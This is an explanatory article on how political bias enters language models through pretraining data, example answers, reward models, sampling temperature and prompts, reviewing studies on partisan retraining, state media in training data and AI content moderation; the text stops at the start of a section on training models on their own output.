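# Political Bias in AI Systems: How It Arises from Training Data and What It Does to Content Moderation and Public Policy Tools

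## How a language model comes to have a political lean

Political bias in an AI system is a consistent tendency of its output to favour one side of a political dispute. Researchers study it mostly in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, which lets it write, answer questions and classify documents. This bias matters beyond chatbots because social media companies use language models to decide which posts stay up, and officials use them to sort and summarise material they use to make decisions.

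In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave one copy of RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, extra training on left-leaning news and another copy extra training on right-leaning news. They then trained both copies to detect hate speech using the same labelled examples. One test post, labelled as hate speech in the dataset, complained about people on the alt-right who support "race mixing with asians". The left-news copy flagged it and the right-news copy did not. Only the right-news copy flagged a crude joke about priests and child abuse, which was labelled as hate speech against Christians. The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, so they don't show how often the two copies disagree. But the copies differed only in the news text they were trained on, so the disagreement must come from that text or from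 chance variation in training.

### What a language model is and how developers train it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training consists of repeatedly making small changes to the weights to improve the predictions. Nobody types in an opinion on taxes or immigration. If the finished model has a political lean, meaning that its answers consistently favor one side, the lean comes from those weights or from the instructions that come with the question.

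The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model for weeks or months on an enormous collection of web pages, books, news and forum posts. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by first training it on example answers, then rewarding it for outputs that people (or other programs) rate highly and penalising it for the rest.

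Most companies keep the details of training secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then 50 or 100 billion from long documents. Post-training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good output. For the larger model, the first three stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. So nearly all the training text comes before any example of how an assistant should answer, but post-training, though shorter, acts directly on the answers users read.

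### Four places where politics can enter

The most obvious source of a political lean is the pretraining text. A language model learns to predict documents, so if more of them argue for one side of an issue than for the other, it will give that side's arguments a higher probability. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every training set sampled for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). Developers also filter the text they collect, and a filter for "quality" or "harm" may unintentionally remove more of one side's writing than of the other's.

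The model is next trained on example answers. Whoever writes an example answer to a question about rent control has to decide whether it takes a side, lists arguments or declines to respond. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through this kind of training. The effect was small or moderate on most political questions, but the lean reversed on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting in two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, for an earlier Olmo model, its developers added machine-written examples to existing collections. A lean in the model that writes the examples can probably pass to the model trained on them.

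Human raters can also give a model a political lean. In the standard method, they pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices by scoring answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) ran matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements through several openly available reward models, and the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was wider in the larger reward models, though these also had different training data, so size may not be the reason. Raters need not be partisan for this to happen. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of post-training, to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, already overlap with left-liberal principles. This argument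 is about what those words mean, and many conservatives would presumably dispute that harmlessness is a distinctly left-liberal principle.

Finally, instructions can give a model a political lean without any training. A developer can attach a standing instruction to every conversation, and a user can ask for a conservative's view or mention a party membership. The language of the question can also matter. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gave models short accounts of a clash between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably. Mistral 7B, a French model, gave odds of about four to one against France when asked in English and about three to two in France's favour when asked in French. The English figure is uncertain because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers in that language.

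*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) helps explain why context can have such an effect. Tam fed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress into Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the classifier ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, although the model itself named the right party for only 64.4% of tweets when asked directly. Tam then shifted the activations along the direction the classifier used to separate the parties while the model completed sentences. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system when the shift went one way and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when it went the other. When Tam removed the direction, a sentence about Bernie Sanders became a neutral biographical note and one about the minimum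 wage came out balanced, but the Medicare sentence still came out conservative and one about repealing Obamacare still came out left-leaning. The experiment shows that the same model can argue for either party's position, but because Tam changed the activations directly, it does not show that an ordinary remark by a user has as strong an effect.

### Reproduction and amplification

How one-sided a model's answers become is a separate question from where its lean comes from. A model reproduces the lean of its training data when its output has the same political proportions as the data, and amplifies that lean when its output is more one-sided.

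Suppose that 70% of the political text on some issue takes side A and 30% takes side B, and that pretraining has given the model exactly those probabilities for a one-word answer. If the software samples in proportion, A comes out 70% of the time, matching the text. But most systems have a setting called temperature, written T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities to give 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. If the software always takes the most likely answer, A comes out every time and B never appears, despite making up 30% of the text. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, so at T = 2, A comes out about 60% of the time.

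Post-training changes the probabilities themselves. The aim is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the earlier model. Let p be the new probability of A, and let r_A and r_B be the rewards for the two answers. Training then looks for the p that maximises

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − β·[p·ln(p/0.7) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/0.3)]

The bracket, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p is still 0.7 and grows as p moves away. The number β (beta) is the price of that movement. Setting the derivative to zero gives

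ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.7/0.3) + (r_A − r_B)/β

This is the yes-or-no case of a general result: an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from this result to develop its training method. If A has a reward advantage of exactly one β, its weight becomes 0.7 × 2.72, or about 1.90, against 0.3 for B, which raises A's share from 70% to about 86%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises it further, to about 98%. The same reward advantage for B would instead lower A's share from 70% to 46%, so post-training can reverse a lean from pretraining as well as enlarge it.

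A reward advantage of one β can come from a nearly even split among raters. In the usual model of raters' choices, which Rafailov and colleagues also set out, the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer. If raters pick A in 52.5% of comparisons, the difference is about 0.1. If β is also 0.1, that is enough to move A from 70% to 86%. A 60–40 split would move A above 99%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as a bias of the method itself, separate from any bias in the raters, that gets worse as β shrinks.

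The analysis so far describes a single yes-or-no answer. A real reply has hundreds of tokens. Temperature acts on each token, while the reward usually applies to the whole reply, and training only approximates the formula. A political lean may also appear only in which facts the reply includes, not in any verdict it gives.

Evidence from real models mostly fits the picture of narrowing. Earlier work reviewed in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models with post-training give less varied output than base models. According to the same paper, such a model may describe the spread of opinion correctly but fail to reproduce it over repeated answers. One likely cause, unrelated to politics, is that raters tend to favour answers the base model already produces with high probability, even among equally correct ones, as *Fine-Tuning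 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes. In the example, side A would then earn a higher reward simply for being the more familiar view. The fine-tuning paper also notes that narrowing is not guaranteed and that some models give answers that are too varied.

The shifts measured after post-training can be large. Bladon and Bent tested base and post-trained versions of models from seven companies. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave close to even odds on whether China or its opponent had acted more justifiably. After post-training, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour, which in the formula would require a reward advantage of about three β. In six of the seven model families, the shift went in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region, but with so few families this could be chance, and only Qwen ended up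 clearly pro-China. The test also measures preferences between countries, not between left and right, and a base model may have a preference that a forced choice between two letters doesn't reveal. Still, the results are hard to explain by the pretraining text alone.

Amplification is not always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. When a fact is settled, the model should give the correct answer every time. How often it should favor one side in a dispute about values depends on which of several definitions of neutrality is used.

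### Where the models do their work

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, labels, shows to fewer people or leaves alone. A moderation system typically scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and acts when the score passes a threshold. Developers build these systems either by training a model on posts that people have already labelled, as in the RoBERTa case, or by giving a general language model the written rules and prompting it to classify each post. Tests of these systems often measure the flag rate, which is the share of all posts labelled as harmful, rightly or wrongly, and the false positive rate, which is the share of permitted posts labelled as harmful.

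In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that more advanced AI would take over more of its enforcement (Meta, 2026). *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the new tools build on large language models. By June AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The goal for some types of content was more than 90% by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (RedUSERS, 2026) adds that Meta trained its own model on the decisions of human moderators. If those decisions were politically uneven, the model was trained on uneven examples.

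*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises complaints from some Meta employees to the Guardian that the company's moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do, and that claims it enforces its rules by political affiliation are baseless. The 13% figure does not show whether the systems are politically biased, because it is an average, and a system can make fewer mistakes overall while making most of them on one side's posts.

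Governments usually use AI in decision-support tools, software that sorts, summarises or recommends for an official who makes the decision. An agency might use a language model to rank grant applications, condense thousands of public comments or draft the options in a briefing. The official can overrule the tool in principle, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A summary is also harder to overrule than a recommendation, because an official who reads only the summary may never learn which arguments it left out.

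Showing that uneven training text leads to unfair removals or skewed policy requires evidence for three links. First, a change in the training text must change the model's lean. Counting left-wing and right-wing documents cannot by itself prove this. Second, the lean must affect the task the model is used for. A model that gives left-wing answers to a questionnaire might still classify posts from both parties by the same standard. Third, the model's output must affect the final decision, which depends on the people and rules around the software. A biased flag does little harm if a reviewer reliably reverses it, but a great deal if nobody checks it.

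## Political content counted in the training data

Researchers can count political content only in the few training datasets that anyone can download. Ceron and colleagues sampled the data used to train three families of open models, Olmo, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose families whose training sets don't overlap, so a skew found in all three can't come from shared files.

These collections are too big to classify in full. Dolma 3, the main pretraining set for Olmo 3, takes up about four terabytes. The researchers drew 500,000 documents from it and about 200,000 from most of the other collections. They used reservoir sampling, which goes through a collection once and gives every document the same chance of selection. They left out the code and mathematics parts and discarded text that wasn't in English.

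Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left, neutral or right. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, the policies a text supports, and what it emphasises or omits. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the non-neutral label was used. If one was left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. The Olmo 2 figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, which used a Llama model as the classifier, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

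| Training set | Stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2: Dolma | Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Olmo 2: Dolmino | Late pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Olmo 2: example answers | Post-training | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Olmo 2: better and worse answers | Post-training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3: Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3: Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
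| Olmo 3: example answers | Post-training | 2.3% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3: better and worse answers | Post-training | 1.9% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| Falcon 2: RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Pythia: The Pile | Pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |

At least 93% of every collection is neutral. In the remainder, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranges from 1.7 to almost 12. The post-training sets have the highest ratios, but these are based on few documents. The Olmo 2 sample of example answers contained only 242 right-leaning ones.

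Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both covered the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, Christianity, guns and abortion law. In the post-training sets, some of the most common topics had keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful" alongside "user" and "request", which suggests that some of the political text there consists of example answers to requests for offensive material. It is debatable whether a polite refusal to write a racist joke should count as left-leaning.

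### Could classifier errors produce the skew?

Some of the classifier's criteria are questionable. The instructions list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, but "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States. They also define left and right by the positions of the American parties, although the samples include plenty of text about other countries. One common topic was Indian politics under Narendra Modi, which doesn't closely match the divide between Democrats and Republicans.

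People find this kind of labelling hard too. Two annotators read 200 documents from Dolma and marked whether each supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for environmental protection and 0.48 for budget restraint.

When almost all documents are neutral, even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count of political ones. Suppose that 95 of every 100 documents are neutral and the classifier wrongly marks 3% of those as left-leaning. Those errors alone would add nearly three documents per hundred to the left-leaning count, which is most of the left-leaning share the researchers found in the pretraining sets.

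Ceron and colleagues measured such errors by running their classifiers on news articles that people had already labelled. In the earlier version of the paper, the Llama classifier marked 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. That left-to-right ratio of 2.6 is close to the 2.8 reported for Olmo 2's Dolma, so a collection with no skew could, in principle, have produced about the same result. The newer pair of models still labels 14% of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning.

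The main reason to doubt this explanation is that neutral news articles are often about politics, while most neutral web pages are not. The researchers grouped 30,000 documents that the newer classifier had labelled neutral into 100 topics. The biggest groups were casual conversation, Python code, arithmetic and fiction-like scenes. A group on government and elections held 658 documents, about 2% of the total. A classifier that mislabels a balanced report on a tax bill as left-wing is unlikely to mislabel a Python tutorial the same way.

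The Llama classifier's errors on neutral news favoured the left by 8.6 percentage points, and the gap between left and right in Dolma is 2.7 points. For errors to produce the whole gap, neutral political writing of the kind found in newspapers would have to make up roughly 31% of Dolma (2.7 / 0.086), and the topic groups suggest that it makes up far less.

Other errors undercount left-leaning text. The newer classifier missed 41% of left-leaning news articles and 25% of right-leaning ones. On documents from Dolma, it missed 19% of left-leaning texts and 11% of right-leaning ones. But the researchers left neutral documents out of the Dolma test, because a text that takes no position on the eight policies could still be political in some other way. The error rate for neutral web pages, which matters most, is therefore unknown. The reported direction of the skew is probably right, but the exact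 ratios are unreliable.

In a separate check, Ceron and colleagues matched the documents' web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets. They called an outlet left-leaning if more of its labelled articles leaned left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the matching documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3, but they also made up 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%. Giving each side equal weight regardless of its number of outlets lowers the shares to about 62%, 60% and 52%. The earlier version of the paper also weighted its figures and reported 59% to 65%.

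The outlets indicate a skew in the same direction as the classifier's results, but a milder one. This check may not be fully independent of the classifier, because according to one passage in the paper, it included only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right. It also covers only large news sites, not the blogs and forums that supply much of the web's political argument.

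### Matching the data with the models' answers

Ceron and colleagues next asked whether the models take the same positions as their training data. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed the eight kinds of policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the collection's score is

(S − O)/(S + O)

In the Olmo 2 version of Dolma, for example, 1,427 documents supported a larger welfare state and 438 opposed one, which gives a score of 0.53. For "law and order" policies, 1,310 documents were in support and 1,774 were opposed, which gives a score of −0.15.

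To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 answers per combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers by policy to get a score on the same scale from −1 to 1.

The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88 (0.87 in the earlier version), where 1 means they rise and fall together in a perfect straight line. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.96 between the model trained on example answers and those answers. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer. Pythia's correlation was too low to rule out chance.

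The base models already leaned in the same direction. For Olmo 3, the scores before and after post-training had the same sign on every policy and differed only in size, so post-training can't be the only source of its lean. The base models' positions were weaker, though. Olmo 3's base model and Falcon 2 had no statistically clear position on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restricting migration.

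The correlation of 0.88 is much weaker evidence that the data caused the answers than it seems, partly because it rests on eight data points. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation almost automatic. Support for four of the eight, such as environmental protection, counts as left-leaning, and support for the other four, such as free markets, counts as right-leaning. Any left-leaning collection or model will therefore tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. An imaginary model that favoured the left equally on all eight would have a correlation of 0.93 with the data, based on the published counts for Olmo 2's Dolma. A high correlation mostly shows that both the model and the data lean left, and gives little evidence about whether the model learned its view of each policy from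 the documents.

The comparison also can't show which collection influenced which model. The scores of the four pretraining sets correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb (Falcon 2's training data) and The Pile (Pythia's) correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's answers must therefore match Pythia's training data about as well as they match its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause. Showing causation would take retraining experiments.

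### Supreme Court cases

A narrower comparison avoids part of this problem. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used a survey of Americans' views on 32 Supreme Court cases. One case was about whether states could ban in-person worship during the pandemic. The court ruled that they could not, and 77% of Republicans agreed, compared with 29% of Democrats.

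The researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times per case. They also searched five open training collections for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection". Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers rated 80 documents by hand, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.68, which is decent but far from perfect.

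Two versions of Olmo, the only models known to have trained on exactly one of these collections, correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Both matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. This result is more informative than the one for the eight policies, because if the models and the data shared only a general left-wing tilt, the models should have matched the Democrats well too.

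But most models also correlated with collections they had not trained on. GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, correlated with three of the five, each significantly more strongly than with any human group. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate with its own training collections, perhaps because the researchers examined only English text. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.53 with a collection resembling its training data and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference small enough to be noise.

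The widespread matches may occur because the open collections resemble each other, or because of how the matches were measured. Xu and colleagues, like Ceron and colleagues, used a language model to decide what the documents support. If language models share tendencies in how they interpret political text, those tendencies will affect both the documents' scores and the models' own answers, making them more similar.

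### State-controlled media

Checking whether a text copies a known government article takes much less interpretation than deciding whether it leans left. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran such a check for China. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with about 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from web crawls. For each pair, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted 0.2 or more as a match. At that level, human checkers generally suspected copying.

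About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. According to the paper, there were 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares copied text anywhere on the web with pages hosted on a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

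Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer could not filter them out by blocking a list of addresses. This also helps explain the much lower count in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which searched the FineWeb collections for the web addresses of state media outlets. By that method, state media made up 0.2% of Chinese pages and between 0.2% and 0.6% of English ones.

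State media's share of pages is far higher in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English data, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise at the end of that period came mainly from independent outlets blocking web crawlers, which controlled outlets mostly did not do. The percentages also depend partly on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification, which counts outlets such as Voice of America as controlled, to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

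Waight and colleagues also looked for traces of state media in the output of commercial models. They gave five models the first halves of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The phrases they completed were therefore very probably in their training data, whether from an official site or a copy.

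The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving copies of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, extra pretraining on up to 64,000 documents. One copy received the scripted news, a second received other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers then used GPT-4o to compare these copies' answers to 144 questions about China with the answers of a copy that had no extra pretraining.

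Training on only 6,400 scripted articles made the answers in Chinese more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on web text still answered yes after 64,000 documents, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text.

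The comparison between the three copies is the most convincing part of the study, because it separates the effect of government scripts from that of Chinese writing in general. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because the copies were trained on the new text last, when it tends to have more influence, and their training data had little other Chinese text to offset it.

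If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide their original language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable one. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time when the question concerned China, and 52.8% of the time when it did not. When a language model judged the answers instead, the same pattern appeared in GPT-4o and two Claude models, and also for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. None of these models comes from a Chinese developer, so the refusals that Chinese developers build into their systems do not explain the pattern.

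The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models in 2026 and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. The newer models also completed state media phrases much more often than the older ones.

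However, comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of state media. People who live under censorship may write more favourably about their government for other reasons, such as fear or sincere support, and a model would learn from that writing too. The retraining experiment suggests that this happens to some extent, since ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable.

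A model can also take in state media after training, when software fetches web pages to help it answer. Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of the 16 set-ups and rose in only 2. The answers differed most between languages when the models read only the English-language articles that governments write for foreign readers, taken from the country whose language the question was in.

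## Experiments that retrain models on partisan text

A retraining experiment can test cause and effect because the researchers choose the text and hold everything else fixed. Feng and colleagues began this line of work with an experiment on RoBERTa. They trained the model further on partisan text, gave the retrained models a political questionnaire, and then tested them as detectors of hate speech and misinformation.

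### Six sets of partisan text

The researchers collected left, centre and right text from news articles and the discussion site Reddit. They sorted the news by the ratings of AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets, and the Reddit posts by existing lists of left-wing and right-wing forums. The centre Reddit posts came from non-political forums. A hate speech classifier then removed posts that looked hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing. Each Reddit set held between about 800,000 and 950,000 posts. The left-wing set comes to roughly 35 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions in a modern pretraining set.

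They continued pretraining separate copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early text-writing model from OpenAI, on each of the six sets. Then they gave every copy the Political Compass Test, a much-criticised online questionnaire of 62 statements. It scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic axis and a social axis, with positive scores for right-wing economic views and socially conservative views.

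RoBERTa only fills in missing words, so it can't answer a questionnaire in the usual way. The researchers gave it each statement followed by a sentence with a gap where "agree" or "disagree" would go. They added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support", did the same for words such as "disagree" and "oppose", and counted a difference of more than 0.3 as a strong opinion. GPT-2 wrote short replies, which another model sorted into agreement and disagreement. In a check of 110 replies from language models, 80 took a clear position, and the sorting model got 97% of those right.

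Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were far smaller. On scales that span 20 points, the Reddit sets moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61. The news sets moved them by an average of 0.64 and 0.90.

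Feng and colleagues also split each set at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration. Most copies trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text, though they did not always move towards the side the text came from. RoBERTa trained on later right-wing Reddit posts was more left-wing on economics than the copy trained on earlier posts, and GPT-2 trained on right-wing news moved in a similar way. The researchers suggest that the models picked up anti-establishment feeling on the American right, which is plausible but untested.

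The researchers tested whether longer training could produce an extremist model by giving RoBERTa more partisan text and more passes through it. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score moved somewhat but remained far from 10 or −10. They caution that a more determined attempt might succeed, and later work on fine-tuning suggests that this caution was justified.

### What the partisan copies did as detectors

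The researchers next trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan copies (left and right, news and Reddit) to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and settings for all five. The main hate speech dataset had about 160,000 posts, grouped by the people they were about, and the misinformation dataset had about 30,000 items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

Overall performance at detecting hate speech hardly changed. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts, was 88.74% for the original model and between 88.34% and 88.78% for the four copies. Misinformation detection changed more. The original scored 88.80%, the left-news copy 88.61% and the right-Reddit copy 86.01%.

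The results differed more for individual groups than in total. The table shows two of the ten groups, with the accuracy and "caught" columns taken from the paper. The false positive rates are calculated here from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures, which are consistent with one another if about 30% of the posts in each group were hateful.

| Extra training text | Black people: accuracy | Hateful posts caught | False positive rate | Christians: accuracy | Hateful posts caught | False positive rate |
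|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left news | 89.9% | 84.7% | 7.8% | 87.8% | 74.1% | 6.6% |
| Left Reddit | 89.8% | 87.0% | 8.9% | 87.7% | 74.1% | 6.8% |
| Right news | 88.8% | 85.3% | 9.7% | 89.6% | 81.7% | 7.1% |
| Right Reddit | 88.0% | 87.4% | 11.7% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 9.0% |

According to the paper, left-leaning copies are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning copies are better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The accuracy scores roughly fit this pattern. On posts about LGBTQ+ people, the left-news copy scored 90.2% and the right-Reddit copy 88.4%. On posts about white people, the right-Reddit copy scored highest of the four at 86.9% and the left-Reddit copy lowest at 85.1%. The pattern holds only partly for posts about men, on which the right-news copy did best and the right-Reddit copy did worst.

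The right-Reddit copy caught slightly more of the hateful posts about Black people than any other copy, so the figures don't support the conclusion that right-leaning copies let more racism through. Its accuracy was lower because it also flagged far more harmless posts about Black people. A platform using it would have removed more legitimate posts, which is a different harm from leaving racist ones up. The "race mixing" post that only the left-leaning copies flagged is also unrepresentative, since all four copies caught 87% or 88% of hate speech against Asian people.

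The result for Christians is closer to the usual expectation. The right-news copy caught 7.6 percentage points more of the hateful posts than the left-news copy, with almost the same false positive rate. The published percentages fit a test set of 355 hateful posts, which would make the gap 27 posts. That gap is probably more than noise, but the paper gives no margin of error for individual groups.

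Feng and colleagues report that, when detecting misinformation, left-leaning copies were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with left-wing ones, and that right-leaning copies did the reverse. The left-news copy was 93.1% accurate on items from Fox News and 96.3% on those from National Review, compared with 87.6% for CNN and 82.2% for the Guardian. However, some of these samples appear very small. The National Review figure is consistent with 26 correct answers out of 27, and the Guardian figure with 37 out of 45, so a single item could move the score by two to four points. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, also shows no clear partisan pattern. The right-news copy had lower precision than the left-news copy on Fox items (88.6% versus 95.2%) but higher precision on items from Breitbart, another right-wing outlet (95.0% versus 88.0%).

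Both tests also rely on labels supplied by people, so a model whose outlook resembles theirs will score higher for that reason alone. A lower score for the copies trained on right-wing text could mean that they judge worse, or that they judge differently from the labellers.

### Combining models of different leans

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose a "partisan ensemble", which combines the decisions of model copies with different political leans. On the main hate speech dataset, it reached a balanced accuracy of 90.21%, against 88.78% for the best single copy and 88.58% for the average copy. On misinformation, it reached 90.88%, against 88.61% for the best single copy.

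The gains are real, but they may have little to do with the models' political leanings. Combining several separately trained models usually improves accuracy because their random errors partly cancel out. The paper does not report the obvious control, an ensemble of models that all lean the same way. An ensemble also takes more computing power to run, and the researchers note that people may still have to decide cases where its models disagree. Better average accuracy would not guarantee that the ensemble treats each side's posts equally.

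### Does this count as amplification?

Feng and colleagues describe their models as reinforcing the polarisation in the training text. Under the definition used here, that would be amplification only if the output were more one-sided than the text, and they never measured the two on the same scale. Their results suggest the opposite, since training on text drawn entirely from one side's forums or news outlets typically moved a model by a point or two out of 20. This looks like diluted reproduction, with the model's earlier training limiting the shift.

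The experiment still showed, as document counts cannot, that partisan text can change which mistakes a detector makes, even when the text contains no open hatred. It did not show how large the effect would be in a 2026 model. The base version of RoBERTa has about 125 million weights, compared with 8 billion in one of the smaller Llama models, and it never went through the post-training that makes a chatbot. The partisan text also came after the rest of its pretraining and was not mixed with other text. A platform that gives a large model written rules and asks it to classify posts is using a quite different system, but one that trains a model on moderators' past decisions, as Meta reportedly has, is closer to the 2023 experiment.

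### Training models on their own output

Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote. If each model slightly exaggerates the political lean of its training text, and the next model trains on its output, a small imbalance could grow with each generation. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this idea with GPT-2 in *Bias Amplification* (2024).

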